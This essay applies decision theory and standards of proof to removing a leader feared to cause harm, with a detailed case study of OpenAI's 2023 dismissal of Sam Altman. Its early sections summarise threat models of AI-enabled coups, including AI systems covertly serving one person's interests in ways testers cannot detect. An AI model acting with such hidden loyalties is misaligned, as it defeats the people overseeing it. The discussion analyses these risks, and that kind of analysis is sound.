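# How much evidence justifies acting against a feared leader before harm occurs

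## How much evidence acting before harm requires

Preemptive action against a leader means curbing that person's power because others expect them to cause harm. For example, directors might dismiss a chief executive who seems about to stake the company on a fraud, or officials might move against a president who appears to be preparing to stay in office past the legal term. Early evidence in such cases tends to be open to innocent explanations. It might be an evasive answer, a loyalist in a new post, or a report that never reached the board. Conclusive proof may come only after the leader has done what people feared or gained control over whoever could have stopped it.

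When harm is reversible, waiting is usually sensible, since a court can order compensation and a board can dismiss someone next month as easily as this month. The hard cases involve irreversible harm, which includes the leader becoming impossible to remove. In those cases, the people responsible need to set an evidence threshold, meaning how strong the evidence must be to justify a given measure, while the evidence is still poor.

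### Why AI company leaders are a hard case

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, make this problem more acute. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest explanation of why. It argues that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems good enough to replace them would remove that check, so a handful of people, or even one person, could take over a state, including an established democracy. The report names the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the most likely to try.

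If this argument is right, there would be few potential witnesses, because few people would need to cooperate. Much of the preparation could also stay hidden, because AI systems might serve one person's interests in ways that testers find very hard to detect. Secrecy about the systems themselves makes evidence even harder to get. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, where outsiders cannot confidently judge their uses or risks from public evidence.

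Estimates of how likely any of this is are rough guesses. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyber offence, well beyond what existed in April 2025. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by any route, at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He saw few effective checks on the heads of AI companies, but also several ways a plot could fail. The executive might balk at such an egregious step, the technical part might not work, or people might have recognised the danger and imposed controls by then.

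The pseudonymous nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes led by a company head make up only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, thinks a leading company could gain unprecedented power, but notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another in capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not enough to show that catastrophe will follow. An accuser also has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction would fail.

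### The threshold rule

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to set the threshold. Let p be the probability that the leader will do the harm if nobody intervenes. Let W be the cost of acting wrongly, against a leader who would have done no harm, and M the cost of wrongly failing to act. Acting risks W only if the leader is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Waiting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is the better choice when

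pM > (1 − p)W

and, once the terms in p are on one side, that becomes

p > W / (W + M).

Suppose wrongly removing a leader does 10 units of damage, through lost leadership and broken trust, and the feared harm would do 90. The threshold for removal is then 10/100, or 10%. If the feared harm would do 990 units of damage, the threshold drops to 10/1,000, or 1%. A provisional suspension temporarily and reversibly limits the leader's powers while someone examines the facts. If a mistaken suspension does 1 unit of damage and the feared harm would do 90, the threshold for suspension is 1/91, or about 1.1%. Each measure therefore has its own threshold, and evidence far too weak to justify removal can be enough to justify suspension.

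The rule comes from work on juries by the legal scholar John Kaplan, who proposed it in the late 1960s. A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, derives it with M as the harm of acquitting a guilty person and W as the harm of convicting an innocent one. If a false conviction is ten times worse than a false acquittal, the old ratio of the English jurist William Blackstone, the formula yields 10/11, or 91%. The same reasoning requires near certainty in criminal courts but lets a board act on a 10% risk, because the harms differ. The law article *Burden of Proof* compares this with medicine, where a doctor deciding whether to treat weighs the likelihood of disease against how much treatment would help the sick and harm the healthy.

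The short formula omits the losses from correctly removing a dangerous leader. Removal still disrupts the organisation, and it may not work. Let C be the total loss from acting when the leader is in fact dangerous. The threshold becomes W / (W + M − C). With W at 10, M at 90 and a loss of 10 from disruption whether or not the leader is dangerous, it rises from 10% to 11%. If removal also has only an even chance of preventing the harm, because the leader may return or allies may carry on, C is 10 plus half of 90, and the threshold doubles to 22%. Directors therefore need stronger evidence when they doubt that removal will prevent the harm.

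### Where the rule strains

The rule's weakest input is M. If an accuser imagines a harm of a million units, and removing the leader would do 10 units of harm, the rule requires a probability of only about 0.001%. Nobody can show that the probability for a powerful person is lower than that. The United States government endorsed similar reasoning in its 2002 National Security Strategy, which McMahan quotes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*: "The greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction". On that view, the case for anticipatory action holds even when the time and place of an attack are uncertain.

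Part of the answer is that W can grow too. If a leader has enough power to cause a catastrophe, hastily handing that power to somebody else can also cause one. The people who remove the leader may be the ones to fear. With M at 990 and W at 110, the threshold is back at 10%. Accusers tend to make high estimates of the harm they fear and forget to do the same for the harm a mistaken removal could cause.

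There is also no agreed way to measure these costs. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) applies the formula to detaining people whom a court expects to commit violence, and reviews surveys that tried to measure the costs. When researchers asked about restraints in psychiatric hospitals, the median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median psychiatrist thought one failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Under the formula, those answers give thresholds of about 99% and 12.5%. A chief executive's loyal staff and worried directors would probably disagree almost as widely.

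Jellema tried to set a threshold by assuming that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times worse than detaining a harmless one. This gave a threshold of about 10%, which Jellema judged far too low for a detention of up to two years. After reconsidering how bad each error would be, Jellema arrived at around 50%. To a degree, this is adjusting the inputs until the answer looks right, but the method makes people state how bad they assumed each error to be, so others can challenge those assumptions.

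It is also a mistake to use general forecasts in place of evidence about a person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nonplus's 8% is divided equally among five company heads. Each then carries a 1.6% risk, which is above the 1.1% threshold for a suspension, so the formula would seem to justify suspending all five with no evidence about any of them. This wrongly assumes that a suspension would avert the whole risk. If the danger comes with the position, the successor inherits it, and removing the person achieves nothing. The calculation should count only how much more dangerous this leader is than the likely replacement. Forecasts about the industry can support permanent limits on the office, such as the safeguards Forethought recommends, but not a case against the person who holds it.

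Evidence about a particular person usually reaches a board through people with their own interests, such as a deputy who wants the job, a faction that lost an argument over strategy, or employees who sincerely share one view of the future. McMahan raises the equivalent worry about states, whose citizens mostly believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are not. Even a careful doctrine permitting preventive war would therefore be regularly misapplied.

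Who makes an accusation can greatly affect how much it raises the probability that a leader is dangerous. Suppose that 2% of leaders in some position are dangerous, and that a colleague would raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones. If the colleague would also raise it about 9% of harmless leaders, an alarm lifts the probability from 2% to about 17%, which is enough for removal at the 10% threshold. If the colleague is a rival who would accuse 45% of harmless leaders, the alarm lifts it to only about 4%, even if the accusation is identical. Independent corroboration, and documents that exist regardless of who produces them, can therefore count for more than another complaint from the same circle.

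Directors may hold confidential messages or testimony from staff who fear retaliation, while employees, investors and the public see only a sudden dismissal. Given what each group knows, the board can reasonably put the chance of harm at 30% and outsiders at 3%. The gap may be wider than usual in an AI company because, as Stix and colleagues note, public evidence is a poor guide to systems that run only inside the company.

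Waiting does not show whether removing a leader was justified, because successful prevention leaves no harm to point to. Disaster planners call this the preparedness paradox. When precautions work, the limited damage makes the danger look exaggerated and the precautions wasteful. With leaders, the problem goes beyond perception, because most removals may really have been unnecessary. If boards remove ten leaders who each just meet a threshold of a 10% chance of causing harm, and the estimates are sound, about nine of them would have done no harm. The rule accepts those nine errors to prevent the harm the tenth would have done, but in all ten cases observers see only that the leader was removed and no harm followed. Because later events cannot show which removal prevented harm, any justification must already exist when the board decides.

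### Standards of proof

Courts have long experience of deciding under uncertainty. Their standards of proof, which can be roughly ranked by the level of certainty they require, provide ready terms for describing how much evidence is needed.

| Standard | What it asks for | Rough probability | Costs under which the formula gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable cause | Specific facts that would lead a sensible person to suspect | Below 50%; no agreed figure | W smaller than M |
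| More likely than not | Evidence that tips the balance | Just over 50% | W equal to M |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A firm belief, with little serious doubt | Well above 50%; no agreed figure | W larger than M |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Near certainty | About 90% to 99% | W about 9 to 99 times M |

Ordinary civil suits use the "more likely than not" standard. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout explains that nobody is punished when a criminal court declines to convict, but in an accident case somebody bears the loss whatever the judge does, so refusing to decide is not neutral. The same reasoning applies to a board, which chooses who will carry the risk when it leaves a dangerous leader in place. Some graver civil findings, such as fraud or the loss of citizenship, require clear and convincing evidence.

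These standards were developed for judging past events and are hard to apply to forecasts. No director could honestly claim to have "clear and convincing evidence that the chief executive will seize power." Jellema describes how some legal systems address this problem for dangerous offenders by separating the size of the risk from confidence in the evidence for it. A court can find beyond reasonable doubt that someone is likely to do serious harm. On one reading, the court must be sure of the present facts (age, record, diagnosis) that place the person in a group with a known risk. On another, it must be sure that the risk estimate is not due to chance. For one real assessment tool, a predicted risk of at least 65% was enough to give 90% confidence that the true risk exceeded 50%.

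Critics have called the two-level standard a sleight of hand because strict-sounding words can hide a low probability of harm. The complaint is fair if the court conceals the lower number. Still, separating proof of facts from the estimate of risk seems to be the most useful idea the legal literature offers for dealing with leaders. A board can require firm proof that the chief executive misled it about a safety review, then act on the modest but serious risk that fact implies. Other people can check the fact. The leader can also respond to it, which is hardly possible with a forecast.

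Jellema reports two further requirements from the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin. The rule should name the kind of harm and the period in which people expect it, and nobody should use a severe measure where a milder one would reduce the risk enough. The threshold formula also favors the milder measure, because it has the smaller W. Evidence also supports making the rule precise. When researchers asked judges what probability of violence would justify a short involuntary hospital stay, the answers ranged from 1% to 56%.

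### Preemption and prevention in the ethics of war

In debates about war, lawyers and philosophers distinguish preemptive force, used against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive force, used against a threat that may mature later. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, places the two on a continuum of time, with prevention at the distant end, where nobody can say when or where the attack would come. This report uses "preemptive action" for both, because the harm a board fears from a leader can fall anywhere on that continuum.

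The classic test for acting before harm occurs comes from a raid in December 1837. During a rebellion in Upper Canada, American sympathisers were using the steamboat *Caroline* to supply rebels on an island in the Niagara River. Canadian militiamen crossed the border at night, drove off the crew and set fire to the ship. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *The Merits of the Case* dates his note to 24 April 1841 and says the test is usually divided into necessity, proportionality and imminence. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid met the test.

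The Caroline test permits preemptive action only when a threat leaves "no moment for deliberation." Almost no removal of a leader could pass this test, because a board that has time to call a meeting has time to deliberate. Taken literally, the test would forbid preemptive action in nearly every case where it might do some good.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer allows a first strike earlier, once there is "sufficient threat". This requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. Boastful talk, growth in a rival's power and fear are not enough by themselves. Walzer applies this standard to Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled United Nations forces and closed the Straits of Tiran, and its president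 had declared that the goal in a war would be Israel's destruction. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the fighting, but still finds the Israeli strike legitimate because Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised indefinitely while the Egyptian army waited on the border.

McMahan suggests that closeness in time matters mostly as evidence, since an attack in progress makes harm very probable and a distant threat usually does not. He imagines a patient who will be paralysed in a week and has found an enemy's detailed plans to kill him then, while the police refuse to believe it. That danger is not imminent, yet it is more certain than many that are. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, goes further and holds that certainty of the coming wrong is what separates preemption from prevention. If that is right, a board can act before the last moment if its evidence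 is as good as the last moment would normally supply.

Walzer's conditions apply unevenly to institutions. Intent is the hardest to use, since ambition is part of a chief executive's job and talk of remaking the world is common in the AI industry. Active preparation works better because it leaves evidence. If a leader strips a committee of its powers or withholds documents from people entitled to them, others can date and prove it. In an AI company, though, the preparation might look like ordinary engineering. The danger of waiting becomes a question of whether the board will still be able to remove the leader in six months.

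Dismissing an executive also differs greatly from going to war, in ways that both lower and raise the evidence required. War kills people who may have done nothing wrong, while a dismissed executive loses a post held on behalf of others, so W is far smaller for a dismissal and weaker evidence can suffice. But Walzer allows states to act early partly because they have no police to call, whereas a company has courts, regulators and a government above it. People disagree about how much weight this deserves in the AI case. nonplus trusts governments to notice a company that has become too powerful and stop it. Davidson, speaking to AXRP, thought the existing constraints on the companies were very weak. A director who shares Davidson's view has reason to act sooner than one who shares nonplus's.

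McMahan's deeper objection concerns justice. He asks what the target has done to become liable to attack. Even someone who thinks prison exists only to protect the public can insist that only people who have committed a crime be sent there. The law partly addresses this problem by making certain preparations, such as conspiracy, crimes in themselves. An institution can do something similar with a triggering standard, a rule written in advance that states which facts permit or require action, who must be shown them, and how strong the proof must be. If a rule forbids a chief executive to hide safety results from the board, one who hides them has already broken it, and the board no longer has to base its case on a prediction.

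### Legal power and legitimacy

McMahan separates the legality of preventive war from its morality. Preventive war is indisputably illegal, but its morality is an open question. Acting against a leader, by contrast, is often legal whether or not it is justified. Many boards, for example, may lawfully dismiss a chief executive for almost any reason or none. Legitimacy is the further question of whether those affected have good reason to accept the decision, and it has at least four parts.

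The body that acts must have the authority to do so under rules set before the dispute began. The risk must exceed the threshold for the measure it chose, and the evidence must not come only from the leader's rivals. The body should also follow a fair procedure, which normally means telling the leader the allegations and hearing the answer. If warning the leader would let the harm go ahead, a suspension followed by a prompt hearing can keep most of the protection that a fair procedure gives.

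Acceptance is the most awkward of the four. In the AXRP interview, Davidson summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of military coups, in which soldiers mostly side with whoever they expect to win, whatever they privately prefer. Employees and investors can behave similarly when they watch one another to see whether a dismissal will last. They may accept a bad removal because it looks settled, or defeat a good one because it does not, so acceptance cannot prove that the grounds were sound. But in practice a removal needs acceptance to succeed. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023 and had him back within days. A removal that people are likely to reverse prevents less harm, so it needs stronger evidence. Directors who can show their reasons to the people whose cooperation they need may therefore be able to act on a lower probability than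 directors who cannot.

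## OpenAI in 2023: what the directors knew when they removed Sam Altman

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim head of the company. The four were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). The public heard only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

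Much of the evidence behind the vote came out through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now runs a competing AI company, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. In 2025 lawyers took depositions, which are sworn interviews before a trial, from most of the people involved, and the court unsealed parts of them in January 2026 (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case that spring and rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman, because the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins.

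Sworn testimony is better evidence than anonymous leaks, because witnesses can face prosecution for lying and opposing lawyers can question them. But these witnesses were recalling events more than a year old, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. A fact sworn to in 2026 also helps to justify the vote only if the directors knew it in November 2023.

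### The board's power to dismiss

OpenAI was a nonprofit corporation that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held the other two board seats, so the four signatories were a majority. They also removed both men from the board.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports testimony on what a nonprofit board may do from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer explained that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe care and loyalty to its mission. One of their most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and they may properly dismiss one who they conclude is not advancing the mission. Schizer was a paid witness describing customary practice, but OpenAI's side has not really contested the board's power to dismiss the chief executive. The law firm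 WilmerHale, which later reviewed Altman's dismissal for the company, accepted that the board had acted within its discretion.

The directors therefore did not have to prove wrongdoing, or show that harm was coming, before they dismissed Altman. Their duty of care required them to inform themselves, but no rule specified how sure they had to be. They had to judge for themselves how much evidence was enough, as did the people who would have to accept the result.

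McCauley's testimony explains why the directors cared so much about candour. She had joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. That structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Part-time directors cannot watch a research laboratory themselves, so a chief executive who withholds information can make their legal powers useless.

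### Sutskever's memo

The longest document the directors had was a 52-page memo by Sutskever, who described its origins in a deposition on 1 October 2025. He had been talking to the three independent directors about Altman when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then put together the memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought dismissal was appropriate.

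In the deposition, Sutskever agreed that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible earlier. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told the jury that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. Both accounts suggest he reached his conclusion before he wrote the memo, so the directors had reason to check it.

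Sutskever's memo about Altman was 52 pages long, but The New Yorker has put the material at about 70 pages. The two figures probably count different things. The higher one may include a critical memo about Brockman that Sutskever also sent the board, though he didn't give its length in his testimony.

Most of the screenshots, and possibly all of them, came from Murati. She was also the source for a good deal of the text. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, took Sutskever through the people he had named and asked whether he had spoken to them:

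- Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, was the person whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported. Sutskever had not spoken to him.
- Brad Lightcap, another executive, was the original source of a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Lightcap told Murati, Murati told Sutskever, and Sutskever told the directors. He did not check it with Lightcap.
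- Diane Yoon had attended meetings between Altman and Murati that Sutskever discussed under a heading about "subtle retaliation". He had not spoken to her.
- Peter Welinder appeared in the memo as a witness. As far as Sutskever knew, neither he nor anyone else on the board had spoken to him.
- Brockman had, according to Murati, been more or less fired by the payments company Stripe. Sutskever did not ask Brockman about it.

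Sutskever had also suggested that the directors talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" Murati.

Where Sutskever was relaying Murati's account, the directors should have counted the two of them as one witness, however senior they were. In the earlier example, an alarm from one reasonably careful colleague raised a 2% suspicion to about 17%. A second alarm of the same quality would raise it to about 67% if the second person had reached the same view independently, but would leave it at about 17% if they were only passing on what the first had said.

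Some of the memo was first-hand. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, which he regarded as lying. But Sutskever was a party to that dispute, and one of the memo's complaints was that Altman had pitted Pachocki against him. Another complaint was about indecision and was little evidence of dishonesty. While at OpenAI, before co-founding its rival Anthropic, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing. He thought the demands were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

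Sutskever's financial interests, at least, gave him reason not to accuse Altman. Heath reports that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board dismissed Altman. By the trial, according to Reuters, his stake was worth about $7 billion. He also said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He had little to gain from calling the company's chief executive a liar under oath, which makes his account of what he saw himself more credible, but not the parts he heard from others.

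### The allegations one by one

The memo's most specific allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023. An internal group called the deployment safety board reviewed OpenAI's models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts Murati's testimony that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip this review. When lawyers asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, and AI Directory reports that she then made sure the model went through the safety board.

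The three people with first-hand knowledge were Altman, Murati and Kwon. The directors had screenshots from Murati but had not interviewed Kwon, although one conversation with him might have confirmed the story or revealed a misunderstanding. In 2025, Sutskever could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had been for or against it, although he said, "Back then, I thought I knew it."

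Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, raised a broader allegation at the trial. He asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But if Murati is right, the review took place. Her evidence supports the narrower claim that Altman misreported legal advice to a senior colleague. That is still serious, because a safety review offers little protection if a chief executive can talk people out of it. However, the claim concerns a falsehood told to an executive, so it does not directly show a lack of candour with the board.

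The directors had first-hand knowledge of how they learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" and had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the launch. Zilis is close to Musk and his lawyers represented her, so her evidence needs some caution, but she and Toner agree on this point. Emails and board papers would show whether anyone had told the directors in advance.

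In Altman's favour, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people expected it to become one of the world's most popular products. A busy chief executive could have thought it too minor to mention to the board. The directors also had a year to dismiss him over the episode and did not, so at the time they must have thought they could put it right.

OpenAI had set up the start-up fund to invest in young AI companies, and the directors came to believe that Altman had not told them he owned it. Ownership is a matter of record, and the directors knew firsthand what he had told them, so this allegation depended little on Murati or Sutskever. Altman says he did not benefit from the fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of enriching himself, but it does not explain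 why the board had to find out for itself. Zilis had a related worry about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. She knew about the investments, but objected that the deal was a major bet on speculative technology.

In the India test, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tried out GPT-4 before the safety board had approved it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. The safety board's records could prove that approval was missing, but not what Altman knew about it, and he could hardly have reported a lapse he had not heard of. Hagey's reporting includes a related episode that is worse for him, though it rests on interviews and not on sworn evidence. Altman reportedly assured the directors that the safety board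 had approved three additions to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This is probably the best example the directors had of Altman telling them something untrue about safety, because they could check his statement against a written record.

The last allegation was about Toner's own board seat. In October 2023 she published a paper that included some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety and, as Sutskever remembered it, praise for Anthropic. McCauley testified that Altman then misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley knew her own opinion, but proving that Altman had lied also required the other director's account of what he had said, which the directors could get by talking to one another.

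The complaint was about how Altman tried to remove Toner; the attempt was not misconduct in itself. Sutskever thought her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. But if Altman invented one director's view to win over another, he was interfering with the body meant to supervise him. For a board worried about losing control of its chief executive, that is more alarming than a poorly announced product. Altman has answered this charge only as part of his general denial.

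### A pattern of behaviour

None of the directors claimed that a single incident decided the matter. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner as saying, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause." The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. Toner said that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, and that what he and Murati told the board added significantly to worries the directors already had.

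McCauley gave a similar account. She described "buckets of concerns", covering resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff, and repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's behaviour. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She was also concerned that others in the company had begun to copy his behaviour (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

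A pattern of incidents is stronger evidence of dishonesty when their possible innocent explanations are independent. If each of five incidents has a 50% chance of an innocent explanation, and the explanations are independent, the chance that all five are innocent is only about 3%. But in this case the explanations may well be connected. At a fast-growing company where nobody routinely briefed the board, the directors could have gone uninformed about ChatGPT, the fund and the India test without anyone intending to deceive them. That would still be a failure of oversight, and Altman would be responsible for much of it, but it would not make him a liar. The alleged misstatements to Murati, to the board about safety approvals and to another director about McCauley are harder to explain this way, so they matter more to the case for dishonesty than their number suggests.

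Murati confirmed much of the behaviour but resisted the board's conclusion. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she told the court Altman was "creating chaos", was at times deceptive, and would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. She had put some of this in writing in a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman. In it she complained of constant panic and shifting priorities, and asked him to bring criticisms to her directly. The document is useful evidence because she wrote it more than a year before anyone could have wanted to use it against him. Yet she described her concerns as "completely management related" and wanted Altman back after the dismissal. She said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

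Toner harshly criticized Murati, who in her view never told her own team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to their decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." If Toner is right, the directors voted without settling the basic question of whether their main witness would stand behind her evidence in public.

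Sutskever changed sides too, and within days signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He told the jury that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. But he also confirmed his written charge that Altman had lied, and added that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. His reversal reflects a higher estimate of the harm the removal would do, which is W in the threshold formula, while his opinion of Altman's honesty seems to have stayed the same.

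Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, was also a witness. He joined the board after the dismissal, so he had no first-hand knowledge of what the four directors knew when they voted.

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026 and rejected the accusations as a whole. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo suggested that business associates had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. These answers do little to rebut the particular incidents. The directors had not put those incidents to him before they voted, so nobody knows how well he could have answered them then.

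### Secrecy against checking

Sutskever sent his memo only to the three independent directors. He testified that he kept it from Altman because, if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. When Molo asked what a leak would have led to, he cited only "a generalized concern".

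The directors had good reasons to fear an open inquiry. They suspected Altman of misrepresenting to colleagues what others had said, and advance notice would have given him time to do more of it. They also risked losing their majority. If Toner left, the board would split three to two, and one director changing sides would give Altman's side control. Sutskever, who did change sides within a week of the removal, had recently been open to her leaving. This is close to Walzer's condition that waiting must greatly magnify the risk, since by the time the directors had better evidence, they might have lost the votes to act on it.

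Altman rallied enough support after his dismissal to return to his job within days. McCauley testified that directors heard he and Brockman had been telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Since Altman could defeat the board after it dismissed him, he could probably have defeated an inquiry while he was still in charge.

One weakness in this reasoning is that it partly assumes what the inquiry was meant to find out. An honest chief executive who learned of a secret 52-page case against him would also call allies, produce documents and try to keep his job. Directors who already distrusted him would have struggled to tell a sound defence from a cover-up. If directors deny a hearing to any leader they expect to fight back, capable leaders will be the least likely to get one, whether or not they have done anything wrong.

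Secrecy also made the evidence less reliable. Asking Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon risked alerting Altman, so the directors relied more heavily on Murati and would have repeated any errors in her account. Speed made this worse. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

The directors could have made some checks easily. One of them could have asked for the safety board's records as part of ordinary oversight, without mentioning Altman's job. They could have asked Murati for whole conversations instead of screenshots, and for a signed statement that she would let them use. They already knew first-hand about ChatGPT, the fund and the attempt to remove Toner, and could have written a dated account of those incidents before relying on anything in the memo.

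The remaining witnesses were riskier to approach, but the directors could have dealt with that by suspending Altman first and then spending two weeks interviewing him and the people Sutskever had named. The suspension was the only step that required surprise, and this order would have preserved it. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a provisional suspension is justified if the risk of the feared harm is at least 1.1%, compared with 10% for dismissal.

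Suspension might not have worked. A suspended chief executive can call employees as easily as a dismissed one, and investors might have treated the suspension as a dismissal. If a mistaken suspension did 8 units of damage instead of 1, its threshold would rise to 8/98, or about 8.2%, which is not much below the threshold for dismissal. Suspension would still have had one large advantage, because the directors would have known what Kwon and the others had to say before making the second decision. They could also have told employees truthfully that an investigation was under way and that nobody had reached a conclusion.

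Sutskever has come round to something like this view. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his mind about the safety board episode, he said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He would not call relying on second-hand knowledge a mistake, since it can be very useful, but said it was "an invitation for further investigation". This seems about right as a rule for boards. Directors usually first hear of trouble second-hand, and a board that ignored such reports would learn of most problems too late. The reports can justify interviews, requests for documents and perhaps a suspension. The OpenAI directors went directly from such reports, together with what they had seen themselves, to their most severe measure, removing Altman.

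The directors' own interests were another reason for care. In questioning Sutskever, Eddy suggested that Toner was too close to Anthropic. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president. On the weekend after the vote, the remaining directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled Toner as the most supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other first, and the talks ended quickly. They don't show that the directors wanted Altman out for Anthropic's sake, since they took place after the vote, when the company was in crisis. But Altman had been trying to remove Toner, and critics could link her to a competitor, so people were going to question her motives. Evidence from people outside the dispute would have been the best answer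 to those questions.

### Which standard of proof the evidence could meet

The directors might have been making any of several claims about Altman, and the evidence was much stronger for some than for others. The table gives an assessment of how well the evidence supported each claim on 16 November 2023, leaving out what witnesses added later.

| Claim | Strongest evidence at the vote | Standard within reach | What was missing |
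|---|---|---|---|
| Altman left the board uninformed on important matters | The directors' own experience of ChatGPT and the fund | Clear and convincing | His explanation |
| He misled the board or a director | The safety approvals; McCauley's knowledge of her own view | More likely than not | His version of what he said |
| He misreported legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's account and screenshots | Reasonable cause, and perhaps more likely than not | Kwon's account |
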